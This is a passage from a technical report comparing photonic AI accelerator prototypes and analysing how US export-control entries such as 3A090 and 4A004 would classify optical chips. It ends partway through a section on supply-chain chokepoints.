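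The figure is also much higher than component estimates suggest. At the energies Anderson and colleagues give for conversion and on-chip memory, cited in the previous section, a 128-input array would use about 0.16 picojoules per MAC for those tasks. Lightmatter counts 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components in the package, or 50,000 transistors per photonic component. The control and data-handling circuits probably account for much of the extra energy.

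Accuracy was the stronger result. Liu and colleagues report that ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, kept 97.8% of its 32-bit digital accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Lightmatter emphasizes that its models needed no retraining. Liu and colleagues report the same for ResNet-18, but write that the approach also trains models for low precision to limit errors in more complex workloads.

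Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that the two processors match existing electronic chips in raw performance. Lightmatter's processor does match electronic chips in accuracy, but it is slower than current GPUs. Lightmatter shows a rack of eight servers, each of which can hold up to eight photonic processors. Together, all 64 would perform about 4,200 trillion operations a second, slightly fewer than one B200 GPU performs on 8-bit numbers.

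### Microsoft's optical computer

Microsoft's analog optical computer, described in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025), sends signals around a loop. Sixteen tiny LEDs shine through lenses onto liquid-crystal panels that hold the weights, and 16 detectors add up the light from each column. Analog circuits then apply the activation function and drive the LEDs again. Each trip around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the system repeats it until the signals stop changing.

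The repetition reduces the effect of noise, because each trip pulls the signals back towards the same final state. It also avoids digital conversion between steps. But the computer requires equilibrium models, which are networks designed to settle into such a state, so it cannot simply load an existing language model.

The hardware holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision. It can run a model with 4,096 weights by splitting the model into 16 independent parts and computing them one after another. Kalinin and colleagues used it to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing, and it gave the same answer as their digital simulation for 99.8% of the images.

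Digital electronics performed the first and last layers. The first layer alone has 12,544 weights, compared with 256 in the optics. The signals settled in about 180 nanoseconds, but the experiment sampled them for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise. Fitting smooth curves, a harder task for noisy hardware, took up to 11 repeated runs.

The efficiency figure of 500 TOPS/W is a projection for a system with 100 million weights in 25 modules. That system would draw 800 watts and perform 400,000 trillion operations a second. The existing hardware performs about 0.026 trillion a second, judging by its size and loop time.

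The projection also assumes that a panel with 4 million pixels can hold up to 4 million weights, but the experiment used a patch of 120 pixels for each weight. At that density, the panel would hold about 33,000 weights, and the system would need 3,000 modules instead of 25. The LEDs would also need a bandwidth of 2 gigahertz, up from the current 200 megahertz.

### Heidelberg's rack-mounted processor

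Meyer and colleagues, most of them at Heidelberg University, built a processor with only nine inputs and three outputs but tested it in unusual detail. It fits in a standard server rack and connects to PyTorch, a common software framework for neural networks. Light performs both the multiplication and the addition. Modulators set the weights by absorbing more or less light depending on the voltage.

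A single run gives an average error of 19.4% relative to the correct output, which is about 2.4 bits of precision by the simpler formula in the section on noise. Averaging four runs reduces the error to 10.9%, and averaging more runs reduces it to about 3%, where systematic errors dominate. Over two hours, the error stayed within 1.1% of its average.

The processor classified handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy when it averaged four runs, and about 91% without averaging. On CIFAR-10 it reached 72.0% in a test of only 400 images. Computing the final layer digitally raised the result by 6 percentage points. That layer has 8,192 inputs, so the processor has to split it into many tiles, and systematic errors add up across them.

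Splitting a layer into tiles also takes time, because the processor has to load new weights for each tile. Changing all the weights takes 62 milliseconds, mostly because of the control electronics. The processor has nine inputs and three outputs, so the final layer needs at least 3,644 tiles, and loading each one once would take nearly four minutes. The inputs, by contrast, can change a billion times a second.

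Meyer and colleagues calculate an efficiency of 0.022 TOPS/W, or 93 picojoules per MAC, using a projected power of 2.5 watts for the whole system. They attribute most of this energy to the converters and amplifiers. They compare their result with 5.65 TOPS/W for NVIDIA's H200, which is a sparse rate. The H200's dense rate would be half that, still about 130 times the photonic processor's efficiency.

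Larger arrays are expected to be more efficient, but a proposed 32 × 32 version with four wavelengths would perform only 8.2 trillion operations a second, about 0.2% of the B200's rate.

### Processors that stream their weights

Some recent processors send the weights as light, as Hamerly and colleagues proposed in 2019. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a processor with two modulators, one for inputs and one for weights, and a detector that accumulates the products. It can change a weight 60 billion times a second, which gives 120 billion operations a second because each weight involves a multiplication and an addition. Because the processor performs one multiplication at a time, a single weighted sum over an image of 112 × 112 pixels takes about 0.2 microseconds.

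*Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (Hamerly, 2026) describes a much larger version from the company Opticore, with a 256 × 256 array. An array of that size would reach 1,000 trillion operations a second at about 7.6 billion inputs per second. However, the array needs 256 streams of inputs and 256 of weights, and the system has only 64 modulator channels, so the modulators could supply independent data to only part of the array at once.

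In the preprint *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*, Zhou (2026) reports a speed above 1,000 TOPS. The processor would be the fastest in this section that can change its weights, at more than a fifth of the B200's rate.

### Language models on photonic hardware

The largest language model that anyone claims to have run on photonic hardware has at least a billion parameters. The claim comes from Lumai, a British company that computes with lenses in free space. In April 2026 it launched Iris Nova, which it called the first optical system for real-time inference with billion-parameter models. The optics compute the matrix products while the model processes the prompt, and electronic chips generate the answer. Electronic chips probably also compute softmax and normalization, since neither suits optics.

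The best-documented case is Lightmatter's processor running BERT, a language model that analyses text instead of generating it. Published versions of BERT range from about 4 million to 340 million parameters, and Liu and colleagues do not specify which one the processor ran. According to Nature Asia, the processor also classified film reviews and generated text in the style of Shakespeare. In this system, electronics add up the products and carry out the nonlinear operations.

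The 124-million-parameter model that Anderson and colleagues studied and the 117-million-parameter model that Ma and colleagues studied did not run entirely in optics either.

None of these results shows photonic hardware generating long answers from a large model. BERT processes a whole text at once, and Lumai uses electronic chips for generation.

### Products and trials

The German company Q.ANT announced its second-generation photonic processor in November 2025. It comes as a server that customers can add to existing racks. *Computing at the Speed of Light* (2026), a blog post, relays the company's claims of 30 times lower energy use and 50 times higher performance than GPUs on complex AI workloads. These claims are impossible to check without a named model, GPU and number format. No independent test appears to be public.

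Lumai will soon face such a test. *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* (Photonics Online, November 2026) announced that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, would install Lumai's Iris servers. ARIA's laboratory runs new hardware on real workloads in a commercial data centre. ARIA's chief science and technology officer calls Lumai's technology the most mature optical platform the agency evaluated and promises open, independent tests. No results are available yet, and ARIA's selection of Lumai does not confirm the company's figures.

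Lumai makes the ambitious claims that its servers could reduce data-centre power use by 90% and that pairing them with electronic chips makes each inference at least 16 times as energy-efficient as with electronic chips alone.

If the same electronic chips generate the answer in both cases, the second claim holds only for an unusual workload. Generating the answer could account for at most a sixteenth of the original energy total, even if the optics used no energy. With the energy figures from the previous section and a 70-billion-parameter model serving a single user, the prompt would have to be more than 400 times as long as the answer. With a batch of 64 users, it would have to be about 20 times as long, ignoring the key-value cache. Summarizing long documents might meet this condition, but ordinary conversation usually would not. The claim could apply more widely if Lumai pairs its optics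 with more efficient electronic chips than those in the comparison.

Lightmatter has taken a different commercial path, focusing on optical interconnects. When it announced its photonic processor, it said at the outset that today "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips", and described the processor as research for the future. In *Building What Comes Next*, Lightmatter lists optical interconnects as its production hardware for 2025 and the processor as a paper in *Nature*. The company had raised $850 million the year before and reached a valuation of $4.4 billion.

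Lightmatter's focus on interconnects suggests that customers currently pay more readily for optics that move data between electronic chips than for optics that compute. Interconnects are easier to sell because they work with the GPUs and software that data centres already use. But Lightmatter is only one company, and Q.ANT and Lumai are pursuing optical computation.

### Results compared

In the table, a dash means that the sources discussed here give no figure.

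| System | Array and weights | Precision | Task and accuracy | Latency | Energy per MAC | Source and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | three 6 × 6 meshes; heaters | – | vowels, 92.7% | 435 ps, light's transit only | 23.4 pJ, estimate with drivers | Bandyopadhyay and colleagues; peer-reviewed in 2024 |
| Sydney | 10 or 15 inputs; fixed structures | – | medical images, 90–99%, partly simulated | picoseconds, transit only | – | Sved and colleagues and Manufacturers' Monthly; peer-reviewed in 2026 |
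| Tsinghua, 2023 | fixed plate and analog electronics | – | clothing, 85.5% | 72 ns | not comparable; counts fixed connections | Chen and colleagues; peer-reviewed |
| PACE | 64 × 64; electronic control chip | 7.61 bits | Ising problems | 3 ns per cycle | – | Liu and colleagues; peer-reviewed, company authors |
| Lightmatter | four 128 × 128; electronic control chips | 16-bit format with shared exponents | CIFAR-10, 97.8% of digital accuracy; BERT | – | 2.4 pJ, processor without host | Lightmatter; peer-reviewed, company authors |
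| Microsoft | 16 × 16; liquid crystal | 9-bit weights | digits and clothing | 180 ns, plus 6.4 µs of sampling | 4 fJ, projection for a larger system | Kalinin and colleagues; peer-reviewed, company authors |
| Heidelberg | 9 × 3; absorbing modulators | 19.4% error, or 10.9% averaged | digits, 98.1%; CIFAR-10, 72.0% | – | 93 pJ, projected system power | Meyer and colleagues; peer-reviewed |
| Lumai Iris | free-space lenses | – | prompts for billion-parameter models | – | 16 times better per inference, claimed | Photonics Online; company claim, independent test planned |
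| Q.ANT | – | – | – | – | 30 times lower, claimed | *Computing at the Speed of Light*; company claim |

### Which predicted limits appear in practice

The clearest limit is the electronics, which account for most of the energy use of the Heidelberg processor and probably of Lightmatter's. Electronics also take up space. *What is next for LLMs?* reports that converters occupied more than half the chip in some photonic accelerators for language models. Both processors use far more energy per MAC than a current GPU, but they are also much smaller than the systems for which researchers predict large savings, so their results do not disprove those predictions.

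Loss has had a less direct effect. *All-optical temporal integration mediated by subwavelength heat antennas* attributes the difficulty of going beyond 64 × 64 weights to insertion loss and component size. Lightmatter reached 128 × 128 by adding the products electronically, which avoids both a long path through a mesh and the loss from merging beams. The three meshes in MIT's chip add the products optically, but have only six inputs each. None of the systems described here tests whether a mesh with hundreds of inputs could work.

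Photonic processors have mostly relied on electronics for nonlinear operations, which are difficult to perform optically. Even in MIT's chip, where the signal remains optical, a photodiode's current controls each activation.

These processors' precision is close to what the physics suggests. PACE achieves 7.61 bits, near the top of the usual range for analog optics, and the Heidelberg processor falls below that range in a single run. Lightmatter's results show that carefully chosen number formats can preserve the accuracy of some standard networks, but not whether a model with tens of billions of parameters would tolerate the same errors.

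Slow weight loading has mattered little so far because most of the tested networks are small or reuse the same weights for many inputs. The Heidelberg processor is the exception, and its 62-millisecond reload time would make running a large language model impractical. Lumai's servers should be a better test because they are meant to run much larger models. Measuring how long those servers take to load weights, and how much power they draw while loading them, would be more informative than measuring their peak speed.

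The shot-noise limit has not been tested outside the laboratory. There is little evidence on how a photonic processor drifts over months, or how much two copies of the same chip differ. Meyer and colleagues trained their networks to tolerate general noise so that the weights could run on other copies, but report results from only one processor.

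## How export law defines a controlled chip

The United States controls chip exports through the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains. Each entry has a code, such as 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Codes for computers start with 4. An entry describes a product, and an attached table lists the destinations that require a licence. The buyer or the intended use can also trigger a licence requirement, so a chip that no strict entry covers may still need a licence.

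The two entries that matter most for photonic accelerators are 3A090, which defines advanced chips by how much arithmetic they can do, and 4A004, which names optical computers and sets no performance limit. There appears to be no public official ruling on how either entry applies to a photonic accelerator, so the applications below are inferences from the wording.

### Total processing performance and performance density

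The text of 3A090 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach certain levels of performance. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate in trillions of MACs per second. Under the rule, this is assumed to be the highest dense rate the manufacturer advertises. The factor of 2 reflects the convention of counting each MAC as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer number in the multiplication. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. NVIDIA's B200, which performs 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, has a TPP of 4,500 × 8, or 36,000.

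The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of processed silicon. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this usually means a 16-nanometre or newer process. According to CSET, a Commerce official clarified that the whole area of such a die counts, including its on-chip memory, but that separate memory stacks do not.

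| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory.

The density measure dates from October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated purpose was to stop buyers from getting round the rule with a larger number of smaller chips (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, because newer processes fit more operations into the same area.

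### The analog clause of 2022

The first version of 3A090, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), explicitly covered photonic hardware. Its first three clauses covered digital processors that execute instructions, other digital computing units, and analog units. The fourth added the scores of all three kinds together. A technical note listed "processing units using photonics or non-linear optics" as examples of computing units, along with units based on memristors and magnetic waves.

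The analog clause multiplied the operations per second by 8, whatever the hardware's actual precision, so regulators did not have to decide how many bits an analog signal has. The total had to reach 4,800 for a chip to be controlled, as it does now.

Under the 2022 rule, a unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated an output from N inputs, and every adjustable weight counted as an input. In a 256 × 256 array with adjustable weights, each output depends on 256 inputs and 256 weights, so N is 512 and the count is 1,023 operations, about twice the 512 that the usual convention gives. At 10 billion inputs a second, the whole array would have scored about 20,950. An array with permanently fixed weights would have scored only about 10,470, because fixed weights didn't count as inputs.

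The 2022 entry also covered only chips that exchanged at least 600 gigabytes a second with chips other than volatile memory. With 8-bit numbers, the 256-input array would take in 2,560 gigabytes a second and output the same amount. If its converters were on a separate chip, that traffic might have met the condition, but it would have consisted of analog voltages, and the rule did not specify how to convert those to bytes. If the converters were in the same integrated circuit as the array, only that circuit's traffic with other chips could have counted.

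The October 2023 revision replaced all four clauses with the present wording. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters had complained that the performance calculation was unclear and that the rule did not define "operations". The Bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote it with the help of its technical advisory committee. It also wanted to cover more chips useful for training AI models. None of these reasons is specific to analog or photonic hardware.

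The current wording appears narrower for photonics than the wording it replaced. The Bureau probably did not intend to release analog chips from control, since it described the new paragraphs as wider than the old ones. It may have seen no analog chip near the threshold.

### Whether "digital" excludes optical arithmetic

A photonic chip can count as an integrated circuit under 3A090, because the entry refers to a note under 3A001 for examples of integrated circuits, and that note includes optical ones. However, the word "digital" in 3A090 makes it harder to determine whether the entry covers photonic chips.

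On the natural reading, a chip that does all its arithmetic with light levels has no digital processing unit and falls outside the entry. The entry's history supports this reading, because the 2022 text distinguished digital from analog units and the 2023 text kept only "digital".

A hybrid chip is harder to classify because its digital circuits could qualify as digital processing units. The TPP formula adds up performance over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without repeating the word "digital". On a broad reading, one digital unit brings the chip within the entry, and the optical arithmetic also counts towards the chip's TPP. On a narrow reading, only the digital units count. If the electronics scored 500 and the optics 10,486, the chip's TPP would be 10,986 on the broad reading and 500 on the narrow one.

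The entry's list of examples also supports the broad reading, because it includes neural processors and in-memory processors, and some in-memory processors compute with analog currents. In addition, a hybrid accelerator receives and returns digital numbers, so a customer could reasonably regard the whole device as a digital processor. However, the entry applies to digital units "having" the required TPP, which suggests that the digital units themselves must reach it. The narrow reading therefore fits the opening words better, although the broad one fits the formula better. A company that needs certainty can ask the Bureau for an official classification.

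The optics in free-space systems such as Lumai's and Microsoft's are not integrated circuits. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers, but only those containing an integrated circuit that reaches the 3A090.a limit. When the Bureau of Industry and Security created 4A090, it specified in a technical note that "computers" included analog and hybrid ones. The entry still doesn't cover a free-space system if none of its chips reaches the limit.

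### The score of a 256 × 256 array

Suppose that optical arithmetic does count. An array with 256 inputs and 256 outputs performs 65,536 MACs for each set of inputs. At 10 billion inputs a second, it performs 655 trillion MACs a second. With 8-bit numbers,

TPP = 2 × 655.36 × 8 = 10,486

This is more than twice the 4,800 limit and about 29% of the B200's score. At the same speed and bit length, the TPP of a square array is 0.16 × N², so it reaches 1,600 at 100 inputs and 4,800 at 174. Al-Qadasi and colleagues found that loss limits microring arrays to about 85 inputs, which would keep a single array below both thresholds. But the scores of arrays on the same integrated circuit add up, so five such arrays would reach about 5,800.

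The score measures peak speed, which the array may rarely reach. When the array generates text for one user, it uses each 8-bit weight only once per read. If its memory supplies 6,500 gigabytes a second, it can then perform at most 6.5 trillion MACs a second, or about 1% of its peak. It would need a batch of about 100 to reach that peak.

Low utilization alone does not justify treating photonic chips differently, since a Rubin GPU that serves one user runs at an even smaller share of its peak.

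TPP also doesn't account for how long the weights take to change, a problem more specific to photonics. Two 256-input arrays can both score 10,486 even if one changes its weights in a nanosecond and the other takes 10 microseconds. With a large model and a batch size of one, the slower array would spend almost all its time loading weights. A GPU has no comparable delay. An exporter could therefore need a licence for a photonic chip that is nearly useless for running large language models.

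Fixed weights make the mismatch even larger. Most of the reported speed of Tsinghua's 2023 chip comes from fixed connections. If the Bureau accepted the reported figure and treated the signals as 8-bit numbers, the chip would have a TPP of 36,800, slightly more than the B200's.

| Hardware | Peak, trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP if optics count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg, 9 × 3 | 0.054 | 8, assumed | 0.4 |
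| Lightmatter | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
| Opticore | above 1,000, claimed | 8, assumed | above 8,000 |
| 256 × 256 example | 1,311 | 8 | 10,486 |
| Tsinghua, 2023 | 4,600, mostly fixed connections | 8, assumed | 36,800 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |

One Lightmatter processor would fall below every threshold in 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Eight on a single circuit board could reach a total processing performance of 8,384 because, according to CSET, the legal definition of "integrated circuit" can include several packages on a shared board. If the eight were on separate boards, their performance would not be added together.

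### Bits and die area in an optical chip

The bit length in the formula is that of the inputs to the multiplication. For an analog device, this could mean either the resolution of the converters or the precision the optics achieve. The prototype that Gong and colleagues built has 14-bit converters, but its optics achieve 5 bits of precision, so its TPP would be 2.8 times as high if the bit length were taken from the converters.

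The control list already has a rule for a similar case, analog-to-digital converters. The eCFR text of entry 3A002 defines a converter's resolution as the number of bits in its digital output, not the number of effective bits. If the Bureau took the same approach to optical multipliers, noisy chips with high-resolution converters would score well above their real performance. The 2022 clause avoided this by fixing the number of bits at 8.

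A digital chip that runs twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8 has the same TPP in both formats, but an optical chip that splits numbers to gain precision can have a lower TPP at 8 bits. For example, a 256-input optical array that works at 4 bits would score 5,243. If it builds each 8-bit product from four optical multiplications, its rate falls to a quarter while the bit length doubles, so the score falls to 2,621. The higher score counts, so the 4-bit mode would determine whether the chip needs a licence.

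Performance density works even less well. A purely optical chip has no non-planar transistors, so its applicable die area is zero and the formula divides by zero. The same happens if older, planar electronics control the optics. The entry does not address this case. A chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 would still meet the first limit, but the classification of a chip below that level depends on an undefined density.

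The choice of electronics could determine whether a photonic chip is controlled. A 128-input array running at 10 billion inputs a second and 8 bits has a TPP of 2,621. With a 200-square-millimetre control die made in a non-planar process, the chip has a density of 13.1, well above the 5.92 threshold, and falls under 3A090.a if its maker markets it for data centres. With a planar control die, the chip has no defined density and may fall outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b, even though the optics are identical. The area of the optical die makes no difference in either case.

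A separate rule for chip manufacturers is based on transistor count. Under the eCFR text, a foundry that wants to export a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. One way to rebut the presumption is to show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package contains no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. Either the foundry must package the chip outside China and the other listed countries, or an approved packaging company must package it.

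Lightmatter's package has 50 billion transistors in 12-nanometre control chips, which would put it over all these limits. Its electronics would therefore trigger the presumption, even though its TPP is only about 1,050 with the optics included. An approved or authorized designer could rebut the presumption by certifying the chip's TPP and density, but would first have to decide whether the optical operations count. An optical die without advanced transistors would not trigger the presumption.

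### Optical computers in 4A004

The other relevant entry is much older than the controls on AI chips. Entry 4A004 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012) covered systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers, as well as equipment, assemblies and components specially designed for them. It had no performance threshold. The entry was controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, and the national-security control applied to exports to China, among other destinations.

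Entry 4A004 comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of military and dual-use goods, while the United States introduced 3A090 on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) counts 42 members and notes that the United States has committed to controlling everything on the lists. Germany and the United Kingdom are also members, so Q.ANT and Lumai have to consider an equivalent entry under their own countries' laws.

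In an editorial change, the 2018 rule moved the definition of "optical computer" from the general definitions in Part 772 of the regulations to a technical note in 4A004, because no other entry used the term. The note defines an optical computer as one that uses light to represent data and whose computational logic elements are based on directly coupled optical devices.

The 2023 revision left optical computers in 4A004 and added a paragraph, 4A004.z, for computers that also reach the performance levels in 3A090 or 4A090. An optical computer below those levels still falls under the older paragraph, 4A004.c.

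The first half of the definition fits every photonic accelerator, since they all represent data with light at some stage. The second half is harder to apply. "Directly coupled" suggests that light passes from one optical device to the next without conversion to an electronic signal. "Logic elements" suggests the switches of an optical digital computer, which was a common research goal when regulators were writing such definitions. An interferometer mesh multiplies numbers but contains no logic gates, so a strict reader could conclude that no analog photonic accelerator is legally an optical computer.

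Under a looser reading, any element that computes is a logic element. The MIT vowel-recognition chip would then be a strong candidate for control under the entry, although its optical devices are not directly coupled in every respect, because photodiodes control its activations. Controlling it would be disproportionate, since its three 6 × 6 layers would have a TPP of only about 17 even with 10 billion inputs a second, far more than its heaters allow.

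The same entry also covers neural computers, which may be a closer match for some hardware. The definition covers devices that imitate neurons and can change the weights of their connections in response to earlier data. A photonic chip that trains itself might qualify, but an accelerator that only runs an already trained network probably would not, because a separate computer sets its weights.

Another entry, 3A001.a.6, covers optical integrated circuits designed for signal processing, but only those with an internal laser diode, an internal light detector and waveguides. Many photonic accelerators use a laser outside the chip, which would be enough to exclude them from this entry.

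### Four kinds of hardware under the two entries

The table compares the likely results, assuming that each system is fast enough to meet any performance threshold.

| Hardware | 3A090 in 2022 | 3A090 since October 2023 | 4A004.c, optical computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-optical chip | covered by the analog clause, if it also met the transfer condition | probably outside | possible, depending on "logic elements" |
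| Hybrid chip | covered; digital and analog scores added, with the same condition | digital part counts; optical part uncertain | probably outside if electronics separate the optical steps |
| Free-space system with electronics | only its chips count | only its chips count | probably outside for the same reason |
| Optical interconnect | only the processors it connects count | only the processors it connects count | outside, because electronics do the arithmetic |

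The hybrid chip matters most in practice because none of the larger processors described in the previous section computes entirely with light. It is also the case where it is least clear how the two current entries apply.

A processor's score in 3A090 no longer depends on how quickly it communicates. Under the 2022 rule, a faster optical link could bring a processor over the 600-gigabyte threshold and change its classification. CSET explains that NVIDIA designed chips for China with slower links to stay below that limit, and that the Bureau then removed the threshold. Optical links between separate boards do not combine the boards' scores, even if the links let the processors work together efficiently.

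Equipment that links whole computers can fall under other entries. In 2012, the Bureau of Industry and Security controlled certain external connections between digital computers if they carried more than 2 gigabytes a second per link. It exempted passive equipment, internal connections and network access controllers.

### Current licensing rules

The 2022 rule required a licence to export 3A090 chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. In 2023 the Bureau extended the requirement to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. It also began to require licences for most other destinations when the buyer or another party to the transaction is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

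The rules were looser for less powerful data-centre chips and for powerful chips not meant for data centres. Exporters could send these chips to China if they notified the Bureau 25 days in advance and it did not object.

The licence table in the eCFR goes further and requires a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world, with several exceptions. This requirement comes from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The table therefore doesn't reliably show what the Bureau requires for exports to friendly countries.

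In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed its policy for some exports to China. It now reviews applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Applicants must also meet conditions on US supply, customer screening and independent testing in the United States. NVIDIA's H200 falls within these chip limits, but the B200 does not. The chips still need licences, and their classification under 3A090 does not change.

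If optical arithmetic counts, the 256-input array falls under 3A090.a.1 wherever its maker intends to sell it. Its TPP of 10,486 is low enough for case-by-case review, and a chip with two of these arrays would have a TPP of 20,972, still just below the limit. However, the memory in the earlier example would disqualify the chip from that review, because its bandwidth is 6,500 gigabytes a second and the rule requires less than 6,500.

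The limit on memory bandwidth is a sensible addition for GPUs, since that bandwidth determines how quickly they generate text. But it would hardly constrain a chip that holds an entire model in phase-change cells, because such a chip needs little external memory. No current photonic chip can hold a large language model this way.

If optical arithmetic does not count and 4A004 does not apply, the array falls under entry 3A991.p, which has much weaker controls. As the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote it in 2022, this entry covers any otherwise unlisted integrated circuit that performs at least 8 trillion operations a second, whether or not its processing units are digital. The array performs 1,311 trillion. The entry's anti-terrorism control applied mainly to Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an export to China would need a licence only because of the buyer or the use, for example if the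 buyer were on the Entity List, the US list of restricted organizations.

Until 31 December 2026, the foundry rules in the eCFR treat chip designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries as authorized if they agree to give the foundry information to pass on to the Bureau. After that date, they must also apply for approval, and their authorized status ends 180 days after they apply. Photonics companies that order advanced control chips from foundries would face the same requirement.

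### Performance thresholds or named technologies

A threshold such as TPP means regulators need not predict which technology will succeed. The 2022 version of 3A090 came close to being technology-neutral, because it counted digital, analog and photonic units towards the same total. It would have covered a powerful photonic accelerator as soon as someone built one, provided the chip also met the transfer condition. The present version's formula could apply to any multiplication, but its opening words limit it to chips with digital units.

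Neutral wording still relies on assumptions about hardware. TPP is based on the assumptions that peak arithmetic is a fair guide to usefulness and that a number has a definite bit length. Performance density is based on the assumption that better chips have smaller transistors. These assumptions hold reasonably well for GPUs, but the fixed plate from Tsinghua and the array with slow heaters show how badly they can fail for optics.

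Thresholds also need regular revision. The list sets the threshold for ordinary digital computers in weighted teraflops, a unit of floating-point speed adjusted for the type of processor. The threshold was 3 in 2012. In 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security raised it from 16 to 29 and estimated that exporters would have to submit 600 more licence applications a year if it did not raise the threshold again in 2019.

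An export control that names a technology can be applied without measuring performance, which can be useful when nobody agrees on how to count the technology's operations. But 4A004, which takes this approach, may cover a laboratory chip that recognizes vowels and miss a hybrid processor millions of times as fast. Renaming or redefining the technology in the Wassenaar list also requires all the member states to agree, whereas the United States can amend 3A090 alone.

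A threshold is the better basis for controlling photonic accelerators, but it needs an explicit rule for analog arithmetic. The simplest fix would be to restore the 2022 clause and keep the present way of counting MACs. A fixed multiplier of 8 bits would overstate the precision of many optical chips, but exporters could calculate the score without testing the hardware. The Bureau could also exclude operations with permanently fixed weights, so that passive plates don't receive scores as high as those of GPUs.

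Sustained performance would describe photonic hardware more accurately than peak performance, but a rule based on it would be much harder to administer. Sustained performance depends on the model, the batch size and the memory, so an exporter could choose a workload that gives a low score. The complaints about the 2022 calculation suggest that even peak performance is difficult to define clearly. A reasonable compromise would be to keep using peak performance to determine whether a chip needs a licence, and to consider weight-loading time and measured performance when deciding whether to grant one.

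## Supply chains for photonic chips

Export controls are most effective on chokepoints, which are necessary inputs that come from few suppliers and are hard to replace. For advanced electronic chips, the clearest example is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, since only ASML makes the machines. Photonic accelerators need a different mix of inputs, and China is the country best placed to cut off the supply of some of them.

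The table applies the three tests to the main inputs. No published analysis appears to apply them to photonic accelerators, so the results are inferences.

| Input | Necessary | Few suppliers | Hard to replace | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | not for optics | yes, one | yes | only for the most advanced electronics |
| Indium phosphide lasers | for most integrated designs | yes, for the wafers | yes | yes |
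| Thin-film lithium niobate | no | – | no | no |
| Photonic foundries | yes | no | takes a redesign | no |
| Packaging | yes | at large scale | takes years to build up | partly |
| Fast converters | yes | for the best ones | slower ones also work | partly |
| High-bandwidth memory | for large language models | yes | yes | yes, for those models |
| Digital host chip | yes | for advanced processes | older processes work less efficiently | partly |

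### Why optics can use older lithography

A lithography machine prints a circuit pattern onto a wafer with light. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics accept, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in demanding production. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. These immersion machines can print features of about 43 nanometres. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and typically have an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 12 nanometres.

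Optical components are much larger than the smallest features that DUV and EUV lithography machines can print. The silicon waveguide that Zayets and colleagues measured is 430 nanometres wide and could not be much narrower. The machine still has to print precisely, because small errors increase loss and shift the light's phase. A modern DUV machine can therefore improve a photonic chip, but an EUV machine would add little.

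Manufacturers name their processes after a nominal feature size, called the node. *Controlling Light*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Lightmatter's optics use a 90-nanometre process. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reportedly made Tsinghua's 2023 chip at 180 nanometres, a decades-old node.

The electronics benefit much more from newer processes than the optical components do, because circuits for conversion, memory access and activation functions become smaller and use less energy. Lightmatter's control chips use a 12-nanometre process. Lightelligence's Hummingbird uses 28-nanometre chips, but it uses optics for interconnects and does its arithmetic electronically.

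### Lasers and indium phosphide

Most photonic chips need lasers made from indium phosphide. *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026) describes the material as irreplaceable for sending signals over fibre. Free-space computers can use other light sources, such as the LEDs in Microsoft's. But accelerators with silicon waveguides need infrared lasers like those in telecommunications, because silicon absorbs visible light.

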